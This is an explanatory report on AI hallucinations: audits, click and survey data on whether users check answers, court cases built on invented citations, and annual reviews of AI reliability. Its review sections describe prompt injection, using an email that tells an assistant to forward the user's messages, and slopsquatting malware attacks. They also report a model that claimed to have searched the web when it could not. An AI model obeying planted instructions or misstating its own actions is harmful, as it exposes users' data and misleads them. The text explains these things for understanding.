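With samples this large, differences of 3 to 5 points are unlikely to be chance, but what they mean is less clear. Anthropic compared conversations that had artifacts with conversations that didn't, and the two groups differ in many other ways. It didn't measure polish, although people often cite the study as evidence that users check less when the output looks polished. Anthropic offers polish as one possible explanation and gives two others. Factual precision may matter less when someone is designing a web page than when they are asking a legal question. Users may also check artifacts where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

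The last explanation seems especially likely for code. Running a program and seeing it crash tests Claude's work more thoroughly than asking Claude to explain its reasoning, but only the request for an explanation would count as checking. An experiment could test the effect of polish directly by presenting the same facts in a plain reply and in a finished-looking document.

Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier replies as in other conversations. It recommends treating a first answer as a starting point. That may be good advice, but the finding only weakly supports it, because longer conversations give users more chances to question something, and questioning an answer is itself a way of not accepting the first reply.

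Users of other chatbots may behave differently, and Anthropic notes that its sample probably includes many early adopters. Biswas and Lin's figure for visible checks and challenges is based on different logs and a different definition, so it can't be a baseline for these differences.

### Clicks recorded and clicks remembered

Software can record whether users open a source, which is one way of checking an answer. *How Are Google Users Changing Their Search Behavior With AI?* (McCormick, 2025) reports that the Pew Research Center analyzed more than 68,000 Google searches from early 2025. According to Geolyze's *The Trust Problem in AI Searches*, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

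Even without a summary, people clicked no result in about 85% of visits, so the low figure with summaries doesn't prove that they used to check and have stopped. Google also decides which searches get a summary. If it favours questions that a sentence or two can answer, such as a film's release date, people would have clicked less on those anyway, and the summary would account for only part of the 7-point gap.

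People describe their own behaviour quite differently. In a May 2025 survey, the marketing agency NP Digital asked 1,000 US adults how often they clicked a website link in the search results after seeing an AI Overview. Respondents answered every time (13.3%), often (30.5%), sometimes (41.5%), rarely (10.3%) or never (4.4%), according to Tobitt in Press Gazette.

These answers are inconsistent with the recorded clicks unless the two samples differed greatly. If the 13.3% who click "every time" search as much as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks in 13.3% of visits, well above the 8% that Pew recorded. Adding the "often" group would widen the gap. People may be remembering the searches that mattered and forgetting the many quick ones, or giving the answer that sounds more responsible. Either way, such surveys probably overstate how often people open sources.

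### What people say about trust and checking

Survey results on trust in AI vary widely with the wording of the question. A BBC survey cited in the EBU study found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. In Martin's survey of US web users, 8.5% always trust AI Overviews, 61.2% sometimes do and 21.1% never do. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, found that 50% of people who encounter AI search answers trust them, while 29% of the public trust ChatGPT. These figures don't contradict each other, because the questions concern different products and "completely", "always" and plain "trust" set different standards.

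How much people say they trust AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that most employees use AI regularly but admit to using its results at work without fact-checking them. Many must therefore rely on output from systems they say they don't trust. This can be rational, because an employee may distrust a chatbot in general and still judge correctly that a routine email needs no check.

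Some people rely on AI for decisions where an error could harm them. In a September 2025 survey by the consumer organization Which? of 2,092 UK users of AI search, 19% said they often or always used it in place of advice from a healthcare professional, and 13% said the same about legal advice.

Several surveys covered checking more directly. The marketing firm Clear Spark Digital surveyed 2,127 US adults for *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports on a survey by the consulting firm EY, which asked people in many countries whether they review what AI produces. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a figure for ChatGPT users, and Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*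 (2026) covers a survey by King's College London.

| Source | What people reported on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | Following the links in AI Overviews | 7.7% always, 11.0% usually, more than 40% rarely or never |
| Tobitt | Clicking any website link after an AI Overview | 13.3% every time, 14.7% rarely or never |
| Reuters Institute | Clicking source links in AI search answers | About 33% consistently, 28% rarely or never |
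| Reeves | Clicking links in ChatGPT | About 25% do |
| Clear Spark Digital | Checking AI answers | 17% consistently |
| The Decoder, on EY | Reviewing AI-generated texts, images or translations | 24% in the US, 31% worldwide |
| Times Higher Education | Students checking AI output | Less than half regularly |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the survey questions don't all measure the same thing. Reviewing a translation could mean reading it through for style, and following a link could mean looking for more detail rather than testing a claim. A student who asks a friend or opens a textbook counts as checking in one survey but not in another. In every survey, only a minority say they check consistently. Where surveys offered the option, many people said they check some of the time, as one would expect if users mainly check answers that seem doubtful or important.

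Some survey respondents may not notice when they are reading an AI summary. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,153 US adults in August 2025 how often they came across AI summaries in search results, 13% weren't sure. People who don't notice the summaries are unlikely to remember how often they clicked the links in them.

### The claim that 92% never check

Many articles repeat a much more dramatic figure. AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a page promoting an online quiz, says that 92% of AI users "never fact-check" the answers they receive, and attributes this to an unnamed 2025 report. AI Apps for Authors, a blog for writers, claims that only 8% of people verify what an AI tells them, and cites an article in the business magazine Inc.

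The 92% figure appears to come from Martin's survey for Exploding Topics, a website about market trends. In *Fallacies*, the student blogger aetherscry (2025) criticized an article headlined "92 Percent of People Don't Check Their AI Answers" and quoted several of its statistics. The post says 42.1% of users had found inaccurate or misleading information in AI Overviews, 35.8% had found missing context and 16.8% had found unsafe or harmful advice. All three numbers match Martin's results. The headline figure also fits, since 7.71% of Martin's respondents said they always follow the links in AI Overviews, which leaves about 92% who did not.

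The claim doesn't hold. The 92% includes the 11% of respondents who usually follow the links and the roughly 40% who sometimes do. Martin's question also covered only one product and one way of checking. Someone who ignores the links but runs a second search, or compares the answer with what they already know, has still checked it. The survey supports only the unsurprising conclusion that about 92% of respondents don't *always* click through from an AI Overview.

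Even the figure of 8% for people who always follow the links is doubtful. Of the respondents who said they did, 62.8% also said they always trust AI Overviews. This group is about 4.8% of all respondents, and more than half of the 8.5% who said they always trust the Overviews. Some of them may have picked "always" for question after question, since people who always trust an answer have little reason to check it every time, though it is also possible that checking had reassured them. Pew's click data support the first explanation, because Pew recorded clicks on links in a summary in only 1% of visits, far less than expected if 7.7% of users always followed them.

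The popular claim wrongly counts people who check occasionally as people who never check, but the survey behind it probably overstates how often people follow links.

The respondents also weren't a cross-section of AI users, because all were in the United States and the survey dropped the 88 of 1,115 who hadn't noticed an increase in AI-generated content. Semrush, which owns Exploding Topics, sells software that helps businesses appear in AI search results, so it benefits if businesses believe readers stop at the AI's answer.

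### From clicks to caught errors

Together, the audits and click records are compatible with users investigating almost none of the errors or almost all of them, because the click records don't show which answers were wrong. Suppose Google shows 1,000 Overviews and 90 are wrong, the rate in Oumi's second round. At Pew's rates, people would click a link in the Overview about 10 times and an ordinary search result about 80 times. If they clicked at random, they would open a page after about 8 of the 90 wrong answers. If they clicked only when an answer was wrong, they could open a page after all 90.

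The warm-chatbot experiment gives some reason to expect the lower end, because its participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong. But the experiment's questions were unusually hard, and the chatbot gave few signs of being wrong. Readers who open a page may still miss the error, and some readers will recognize a wrong answer without opening anything.

To measure how often users catch false answers in ordinary use, researchers would need to know which answers were false and what each user did next. They rarely know which answers were false, because most conversations have no verified answers to compare against. They also have only a partial record of what users did, since chat logs, like those Biswas and Lin studied, leave out any checking that users do elsewhere.

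Companies such as Google and Anthropic are in the best position to compare how users respond to right and wrong answers. They could draw a random sample of factual answers, pay experts to grade them, and look at how users responded to each. Outsiders can't do this without access to the logs, which contain private conversations. They would also have to consider what a company gains from the result. Other organizations have a stake in their findings too. Oumi sells the technology behind its audit, broadcasters compete with the assistants they graded, and marketing firms ran several of the surveys. Anthropic did publish a finding that users visibly checked less in conversations with artifacts, which doesn't obviously help it sell Claude. But it reported how often users checked facts without reporting how often Claude got them wrong.

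## Case reports: courts, newsrooms and personal harm

Court records can show both a false answer and what its reader did with it, which audits and usage records rarely do. When a lawyer files an invented precedent, a judge can demand the chatbot conversation and question the lawyer under oath about each check that failed. These records cover only errors that somebody caught.

### Mata v. Avianca

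In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Castel's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the judge's account of what Mata's lawyers did next, is probably the most detailed public record of how a professional came to rely on a hallucination.

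Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, needed decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue the point, and it responded with general statements and cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. Each prompt implied that supporting decisions existed, and the chatbot invented some.

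Schwartz wasn't admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but hadn't looked at any of the cases. Schwartz looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, though it is unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before the next one. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up"; he supposed that such cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

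Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched and couldn't find them either, and in April he ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce nine of the decisions. They said they couldn't locate one, and supplied the other eight. ChatGPT had invented six of those, and the lawyers had only excerpts of these six.

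The excerpts gave grounds for suspicion. *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and breaks off without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". But *Varghese* had the names, docket number and vocabulary of a real decision, so a reader who skimmed it could easily miss the contradictions.

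Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. His first affidavit suggested that this reply had misled him before he filed, but his second placed the exchange after Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was not real. Either way, asking ChatGPT was a poor check, because a model that can invent a case can just as easily generate a sentence confirming it. Searching either database would have tested the claim.

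In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. The penalty was therefore largely for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. Avianca's lawyers, who had a reason to look for mistakes, had caught the problem.

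### Counting the cases

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. The list leaves out invented citations that no court discussed.

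The early count of 116 comes from Willison's blog post about the database, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The next two figures in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The daily rates are calculated from the counts.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
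|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | – |
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | 2.2 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list is almost 19 times as long as it was in May 2025, but it grew no faster between May and October 2026 than in the previous five months. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or five cases a day may be about as many as Charlotin can find and enter. Some of the additions are also older decisions.

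Of the 1,492 US entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). In a smaller British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of entries as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Neither split shows which group checks more carefully, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

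The missing denominator also makes the growth hard to interpret. The number of entries depends on at least four things:

entries = filings prepared with AI × share with an uncaught invention × share that someone detects × share that a court discusses in a decision

US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and 2026 had 361 by October 12. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, more than twice the 2025 total. If lawyers prepared five times as many filings with AI in 2026 as in 2025, that increase would be consistent with the share that leads to an entry falling by more than half. If their use of AI hardly changed, either lawyers have become less careful or courts have become better at detecting and discussing the errors.

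eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, and asks why nobody has since identified a bunch of cases from 2023 and 2024. This isn't a strong argument, since the database records court decisions. If nobody noticed an invented citation in 2023, no judge wrote about it, and lawyers rarely go back to check the citations in closed cases.

Different methods also produce very different totals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Lee's list had reached 100 by late October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom, goes back further and includes suspected errors. The Bureau's count includes some cases without an invented authority. In one, a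 police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could, which is misuse of AI rather than an unnoticed hallucination.

### Errors wrongly blamed on AI, and on people

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief in *State v. Smith*. The lawyer acknowledged that the cases didn't exist and that she hadn't checked enough, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence, separate from Charlotin's database, nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

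Such a denial isn't proof either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US federal prosecutor who filed a document with invented quotations, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that he had hidden his use of an AI tool. If the court had accepted his explanation, a hallucination would have been recorded as a clerical error.

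Even when AI is clearly involved, the specific product is often unknown. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 79%, list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it also has a very large number of users, so this doesn't show that it invents more cases than its competitors. Some entries name products made for lawyers, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the writing assistant Grammarly also appears. Someone using it only to proofread may not expect to have to recheck the law.

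### A prosecutor's search result

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that her written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 appeal judgment. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS didn't give the record to the boy's lawyers until October, and the lawyers discovered that *R v J* didn't exist.

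The prosecutor explained that she had meant a real 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. In their judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". But *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that they found nothing wrong with the legal principles she had attached to the citation, so they firmly rejected the argument that the mistake invalidated the prosecution.

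The judgment doesn't establish how the citation got into the record. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which "understands" that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a chatbot. The CPS says its staff must check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Staff could easily break that rule by accident when AI text appears at the top of an ordinary page of search results.

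The invented case went unchallenged for more than five months, compared with two weeks in *Mata*. Avianca's lawyers received the false citations as soon as Mata's lawyers filed them, but the prosecutor's record was an internal document that only colleagues could check. Many workplace documents never reach an opponent, so anyone judging from court cases would probably overestimate how quickly people find such errors.

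### Real cases, invented law

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows why checking that a case exists isn't enough. The plaintiffs' lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief, which he filed on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The lawyer admitted the next day that he hadn't verified the citations and filed a corrected version. In the July 1 order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge found that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided.

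For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, but it contains no such principle, even though the lawyer had told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

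A simple search is enough to expose an invented case, but finding an invented principle attributed to a real case takes far longer because someone has to read the decision. Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to spot, since a reader can search for an exact quotation but has to judge whether a paraphrase is fair. If models invent fewer cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors will take more work to catch.

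This failure happened despite the lawyer's experience with AI. Brinsa reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but decided not to penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

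The errors don't seem to have changed the result in either case. The judge in *Leiske* ruled for the plaintiffs on the point that the brief addressed, and the English court let the prosecution continue. The main harm was wasted time, which Castel also named first among the harms in *Mata*. But in these cases someone found the error before the judges ruled. An invented precedent that nobody noticed could have changed a result, and it would not appear in any of the lists.

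### Invented quotations and books

Journalists have made similar mistakes, though these don't usually leave a court record. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. The reporter, who specialized in AI, said he had used AI tools to try to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had ended up with paraphrases. Shambaugh noticed because he knew what he had written. The site later dismissed the reporter.

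The original blog post was public, so the reporter could have checked the quotations against it in a few minutes. That would have been well worth the time, since a false quotation can end a reporter's career. He presumably skipped the check because he thought he already had the exact words.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and hadn't checked it. It credited the invented books to real, well-known authors, so the titles were plausible to anyone who didn't know those authors' work well. The writer's syndicate and both newspapers could have caught the error, but each apparently assumed someone earlier had checked the list. In Mata v. Avianca, the lawyer Peter LoDuca similarly assumed that his colleague Steven Schwartz had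 checked the cases cited in a court filing, which Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT.

### A refund and a salt substitute

A customer has less reason than a lawyer to doubt an answer, especially one on a company's own website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

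Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal disagreed, holding that he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. That seems right, because the airline could correct the answer once for everyone, while otherwise each customer would have to check it separately.

laoujin (2026), in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, a set of notes for a talk, treats *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as the clearest example of such harm. It is a good example of a company's liability for its chatbot, but weaker evidence about language models. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. It may have been following a badly written script.

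The best-known medical case has a different gap in the evidence. In 2025, doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and began to see and hear things that weren't there. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

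They never saw his conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may have received a false statement about food, or misapplied a true one about chemistry. The case shows that someone can come to serious harm after following what he took to be a chatbot's advice, but not that the model hallucinated.

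### Whether sanctions and publicity deter anyone

When *Mata* made headlines in 2023, Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. Two years later, he called that assumption naive. The number of incidents has grown since then, but even more lawyers might have cited invented cases without the publicity.

Cases where people repeat a mistake soon after a warning are more direct evidence. The CPS had already cited two non-existent authorities in an extradition case, where a junior barrister copied them from one document into another. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody spotted them at the permission stage, though they were before the court. The CPS accepted that they were inaccurate in a letter dated March 3, 2026, according to Law Gazette. Seven weeks later, the other prosecutor wrote *R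 v J* into her record. She may not have heard about the first case, so this is better evidence that the CPS's warnings didn't reach everyone than that prosecutors ignored them.

Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more. By then they almost certainly knew the risk. Two incidents can't establish how common this is, but they show that a warning alone isn't enough.

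Financial penalties are also modest in most cases. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 and a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. If $3,000 is typical and 27% of lawyers in such cases have to pay, the expected payment is about $800 for a lawyer whose case reaches the database.

Before filing, a lawyer would have to discount that figure further. Suppose, for illustration, that a brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented citation, and that the citation would have a 50% chance of leading to such a case. The expected payment is then $20 (0.05 × 0.5 × $800), which would pay for four minutes of checking at $300 an hour. If the publicity would also cost the lawyer $50,000 in lost business, the expected loss rises by $1,250, enough to justify about four more hours of checking. On these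 assumptions, publicity deters far more than the fine does.

Raising the fine to $30,000 would do little to deter lawyers who believe there is no risk of false citations, as Schwartz said he did. Similarly, paying people in the film experiments only partly restored their caution. Publicity can at least make lawyers aware of the risk.

Courts also tend to punish dishonesty more severely than carelessness. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had failed to verify an AI-drafted brief and hadn't been forthcoming about it. The court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. In August, Choe-Groves (2026), a judge sitting in Delaware, declined to sanction a lawyer who understood the seriousness of his mistake, and contrasted him with Schwartz. This leniency encourages lawyers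 to admit errors quickly, but it weakens their incentive to check beforehand.

*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (Rodriguez, 2026) discusses removing the "safe harbor" for legal hallucinations. Under the current federal rule, a lawyer who withdraws a challenged filing within 21 days can avoid a sanctions motion from the other side. Removing that protection would increase the risk of sanctions for a first mistake, but it would also give lawyers less reason to withdraw the filing promptly.

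Other courts have tried to require the check directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Researchers could test its effect by drawing random samples of filings from before and after the change and checking every citation, whether or not an opponent had complained. This would also give an error rate, which the case lists can't provide because they lack the total number of filings. Software could do much of the checking for invented cases, but someone would still have to read decisions like *Perconti* to see whether the briefs described them correctly.

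## How annual reviews of AI have judged its reliability

Audits, experiments and court lists each cover one part of the problem, so people who want an overall verdict on AI's reliability often turn to annual reviews. Reviewers choose from the year's evidence, add their own experience and often make predictions, which are especially useful because anyone can compare them with later events.

### Brooks and the "boxed in" model

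The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published technology predictions with dates attached on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every January until 2050. In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks (2024) discussed the hype around language models but not their false answers, which he addressed a year later. Brooks (2025) argued that because a model just picks likely next words, "we can't trust its output". He wrote that some of it is great and some is "pure confabulations", and that users don't know in advance how much of each they will get.

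The most important part of this complaint is that true and false claims are mixed together. People would soon stop consulting a source that was always wrong, but when a biography has 38 true claims and 2 false ones, they have good reason to trust it and no sign of which two to doubt.

Brooks attributed people's trust in such answers to two habits. The first is judging what someone can do from what they have already seen that person do. A stranger who explains one disease well, for example, probably knows about others too. Brooks thinks this habit misleads people about machines, which may do one task brilliantly and a related one badly. The second is treating a system they can't explain as magic, with no limits. His example is IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM executives then spoke of offering doctors an assistant based on it in as little as 18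 months, and Brooks considers their plans wildly optimistic.

His explanation is plausible, but he supports it with anecdotes. The film experiments fit it only loosely. Access to an AI made participants far more confident, but nobody tested whether that confidence came from seeing chatbots succeed at other tasks.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) complained that a model gives "something that sounds like an answer to the question". He recalled his first use of ChatGPT, when he was adapting a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, to Apple's M1 chips. ChatGPT gave him the names of functions to call in Apple's software. The names followed Apple's usual pattern, but the functions didn't exist. He found out when his linker, the program that connects code to the functions it uses, couldn't find them. When he asked ChatGPT for the documentation,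 it replied that there was none.

When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar question about an invented precedent, it confirmed that the case was real. Brooks got a more honest reply, but he didn't depend on it, because the linker had already rejected the code.

Brooks predicts that from 2026 to 2035 language models will need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", a prediction he first posted in March 2025. He wrote that boxing models in makes them better, while more training does not necessarily do so. He expects companies to compete over these mechanisms, most of which nobody has invented yet. He also expects useful products to depend on models that can identify which data led to which output. His examples of early progress are coding assistants and the links that Google's Gemini adds to its answers.

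The evidence since then supports what he said about guardrails around models more than what he said about training. On AA-Omniscience, which allows no search tools, the leading model's error rate fell by more than half in a year. The questions changed during that time, but better guardrails can't easily explain the drop.

Links also provide less assurance than they seem to. They give readers a page to open but don't show which data produced a sentence, and Oumi's audit found that the cited passages often didn't fully support even correct answers.

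The prediction will be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't define "lots of mechanism" or set a measure of success. The clearest counterexample would be a popular model that answered factual questions reliably without search, filters or outside checks. Brooks revised his list in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and carried the prediction forward without assessing it.

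### Two meanings of "gullibility"

The software developer Simon Willison has reviewed the year in language models every December since 2023. His 2023 review, *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, includes the heading "Gullibility is the biggest unsolved problem". Willison meant that the models are gullible, though out of context the heading could be read as a complaint about users.

Willison had coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will process. For example, an email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, and the model may follow it as if the user had typed it. Willison saw this as part of a wider problem. Models have to accept what people give them to be useful, but a human assistant who believed everything they were told wouldn't be much help.

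Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, gave an example that involved no attacker. Google Search described a nonexistent film, *Encanto 2*, because it was summarizing a page from a fan fiction wiki. The summary may well have been faithful to that page, in which case software that only compares answers with their sources would have passed it.

| | Gullibility of models | Gullibility of users |
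|---|---|---|
| What is wrongly accepted | False or malicious text in the training data, the prompt or a web page | A false answer from the model |
| Example | Google Search presenting fan fiction as a real film | Someone expecting to see *Encanto 2* in cinemas |
| Possible remedy | Better judgment of sources, and limits on what the software can do | Better reasons and easier ways to check |

Each problem can occur without the other. A model could ignore every unreliable page and still invent a stranger's birthday. Even a user who checked every answer could lose her files if an AI system followed a malicious instruction before she had anything to check.

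Willison's claim that models "believe anything you tell them" is too strong for current ones. In NPR's 2026 test, chatbots challenged false premises from foreign propaganda more often than search engines did. But a model that rejects a false premise in a question may still follow a hidden instruction.

In his 2024 review, he wrote that many users had formed "wildly inaccurate mental models" of what chatbots can do, and that some tried to win arguments with screenshots from ChatGPT. He called this ludicrous, because the models are unreliable and a user can prompt them to output anything. He also faulted the products for looking simpler than they are. OpenAI's o1, for example, couldn't search the web but would respond as if it had when asked to.

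Willison also described the opposite mistake, relying on AI too little. Some better-informed people had given up on language models entirely because they couldn't see the use of a tool with so many flaws. He didn't count these people or those with the screenshots, who relied on AI too much, so his review can't show which mistake was more common.

### Why Willison's forecast about agents failed

Willison expected the gullibility of models to hold back agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. In 2023 he had seen few agents in regular use, and he suspected that nobody could fully solve gullibility without human-level AI. In January 2025 he predicted that agents wouldn't happen that year.

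In his December review, *2025* (Willison, 2025), Willison judged himself "half right". The all-purpose assistant of science fiction hadn't appeared, but systems that used tools over many steps had become extremely useful for programming and search. Five days later, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026), he wrote of all the AI predictions he had made on a podcast the previous January, "With hindsight I did very badly".

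The harsher verdict also seems fairer for the agents forecast. His 2024 review had described both kinds of agent and, "terminology aside", doubted that agents would be useful. His premise held up, since prompt injection was still unsolved at the end of 2025, but he was wrong to conclude that a gullible model couldn't do useful work.

In his first review, Willison noted that hallucination matters less in programming because people can run the code. If a model invents a function, the program fails, and the software can return the error message to the model for another try. He wished for a similar way to check facts in ordinary language.

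Agents improved quickly once models became good at using this feedback. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes the arrival of two models in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as the point when coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

Running the code doesn't catch every error, because a program can run smoothly and still calculate the wrong thing. An attacker can also defeat the check. In "slopsquatting", a term Willison credits to Seth Larson, an attacker publishes malware under the name of a software package that a model invented. The installation, which would otherwise have failed and exposed the error, then succeeds and infects the computer.

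Willison's own habits show how a well-informed user can stop checking. Most coding agents ask for permission before almost every action, but he regularly turns this off despite knowing the risks. "It hasn't burned me yet", he wrote, and he recognized that as the problem. He cited the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who compares this attitude to NASA's before the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had known about the faulty part for years, but successful launches led the agency to stop taking the risk seriously.

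A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If someone has run an agent 1,000 times without harm, and every run carries the same independent risk, the rate of disaster could still be as high as about one in 330 runs, at 95% confidence. The risk may also rise over time, because attackers have more to gain as more people use agents.

So far, though, Willison has been too pessimistic about this danger. He admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen". He then repeated the prediction, saying an attack would happen by January 2027.

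### Marcus and the persistence of hallucination

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on language models alone, has repeatedly predicted that hallucinations would persist. In March 2024 he forecast that the year would bring no robust solution to them. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published that January, forecast that they would remain a problem in generative AI.

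The audits and benchmarks confirm that he was right both times. But these forecasts would have come true whether models were wrong 30% of the time or 3%, so they couldn't help anyone decide how much to rely on a chatbot.

A numerical forecast would have been more informative. In November 2025, a skeptic could have predicted that, a year later, no model would answer more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly while getting fewer than 10% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 58% right and about 5% wrong, would have disproved that forecast. Hallucination persisted, as Marcus expected, but became much less common in some of the best models.

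### What the institutions reported

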